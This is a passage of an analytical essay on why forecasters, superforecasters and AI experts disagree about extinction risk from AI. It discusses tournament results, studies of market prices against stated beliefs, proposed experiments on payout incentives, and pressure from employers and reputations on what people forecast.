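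The superforecasters' mistake about the pace of AI doesn't show that they were equally wrong about its danger. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gave rapid progress a 10% chance, and put the risk of extinction at 2% if progress was rapid and 0.2% if it wasn't. Her overall estimate would be 0.38%, which was the group's actual median. If she now gives rapid progress a 50% chance, her estimate rises to 1.1%. If she becomes certain of it, her estimate rises to 2%, still below the AI experts' 3%. With these figures, her mistake about the pace explains much of the gap, but she and the experts still disagree about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

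The institute also tested whether the most accurate individuals held particular views about long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates for 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the argument that we should trust the low extinction estimates because superforecasters made them, and equally the argument that the AI experts must be right about extinction because they did better on benchmarks.

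The results don't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run questions, because the participants were too similar in accuracy for the test to reveal much. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, whereas a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The questions may also have measured a narrow skill. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who habitually expects no change will score well on such questions whether or not they understand the danger from AI.

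More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that will be stronger evidence for the experts than any single benchmark result, but like those results, it will mainly be about the speed of progress.

### People chosen because they disagree

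After the tournament, the institute ran the smaller project that Ezra Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. They spent about two months in 2023 reading, arguing and looking for questions that might settle their disagreement. The worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

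Critics object that the organizers chose the participants because they disagreed, which is a fair objection to some uses of the figures. The two groups' final estimates differ by a factor of about 170, compared with about eight for extinction in the tournament, and much of that difference comes from the selection. All the worried participants were experts and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, but neither group was a representative sample of its profession. Reporting the worried group's 20% as what AI experts believe would therefore be a mistake, as would calling the two groups' average of about 10% a consensus.

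The objection does not affect the project's main finding that the groups hardly changed their estimates. Recruiting the people who disagree most is a reasonable way to study why people disagree. The participants had weeks to explain their views, and no market price limited what they could say. If the sceptics' estimates had been low mainly because they had never heard the arguments, those estimates should have risen by much more than 0.02 percentage points. But people with such firm views may be unusually hard to persuade, so less committed forecasters might respond differently.

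### The same people with and without money

To isolate the effect of incentives, researchers would have to study the same people and change only the reward. *Are Markets More Accurate than Polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) came close to doing this for ordinary geopolitical events. Traders in a prediction market had to state their own probability each time they placed a trade, which let the researchers compare the market's prices with the stated beliefs of the people who had set them.

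Once combined, the traders' stated beliefs predicted events at least as accurately as the prices did. Using both was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the traders' answers contained information that the prices did not reflect. This weakens the case for dismissing surveys about AI because respondents have nothing at stake, since prices are not necessarily more accurate than the stated beliefs of the same people.

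The result depends on how the researchers combined the answers. Their method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate before, and then moved the result away from 50%. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinction that would justify such weights. People were about to trade when they stated their beliefs, so they had a reason to think carefully. In the 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, by contrast, people whose prizes depended on a lottery made worse forecasts than those competing on accuracy.

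Dana and colleagues' contracts also paid out normally, so the study can't be used to estimate how far an extinction contract's price would differ from its traders' beliefs. Manifold could easily measure this by asking everyone who trades in its extinction markets for a probability before each trade. If the traders' average was 25% and the price was 14%, the price would understate their beliefs. That gap would reflect the combined effects of missing payouts, long waits and unequal balances, but the choice of participants could not explain it.

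A laboratory experiment could isolate the effect of missing payouts. Suppose participants learn from repeated draws that about 10% of the balls in an urn are red, and then state the probability that the next ball will be red. One group earns a payment based on an ordinary Brier score. The second group earns the same payment, except that its members get nothing if the ball is red. A careful, honest person in either group would say 10%, but someone in the second group who cares only about money would say zero. If the first group averaged 10% and the second 6%, the missing payouts would have lowered the estimate by four percentage points. A third group with a fixed payment would show whether people think less carefully when accuracy isn't rewarded. The experiment could not reproduce a wait until 2100, and such a long wait should weaken any effect of money.

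### Jobs and reputations

Forecasters who ignore points may still care what employers and colleagues think. The best data on this come from finance, where analysts publish predictions under their own names. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that analysts whose profit forecasts were more optimistic than other analysts' tended to have better careers, after allowing for accuracy. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering companies whose shares their employer had helped sell.

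Staff at AI companies may be under similar pressure. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept people from raising concerns. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company.

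This is good evidence that some people with alarming views kept quiet in public, but weaker evidence that survey estimates are too low. An employee who would never criticize OpenAI in a newspaper may answer a confidential questionnaire honestly. A survey of company staff could still be too optimistic even if every answer were sincere, because someone who believes that the work has a 50% chance of killing everyone may refuse to do it.

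Alarming forecasts can also improve a forecaster's reputation. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that economic forecasters strayed furthest from the consensus when they worked in businesses that gained most from publicity. A writer who predicts the end of the world attracts readers, and an organization that campaigns against the danger needs donors who think it is serious. A researcher there who decided that the risk was 0.01% would have a strong reason to leave. But publicity rewards unusual confidence in either direction, so a well-known sceptic may also gain by putting the risk at zero.

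Superforecasters have a different kind of reputation to protect. If one gives extinction by 2030 a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast will look foolish to some people, even though events given a 20% chance should fail to happen four times out of five. A superforecaster who says 0.1% will never have to explain a mistake, because nobody would survive to criticize the forecast if it were wrong. Scores that only survivors receive create the same incentive to forecast low, but this reputational incentive would remain even if platforms stopped awarding points.

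Researchers could measure these pressures by telling a random half of respondents that their forecasts will appear under their names and the rest that theirs will be anonymous. If the named AI company employees gave lower estimates than the anonymous ones, their jobs would be discouraging pessimism. If the named staff of safety organizations gave higher estimates than their anonymous colleagues, their jobs would be encouraging it. The two effects could cancel out if the groups were combined, so the researchers would have to report each group separately.
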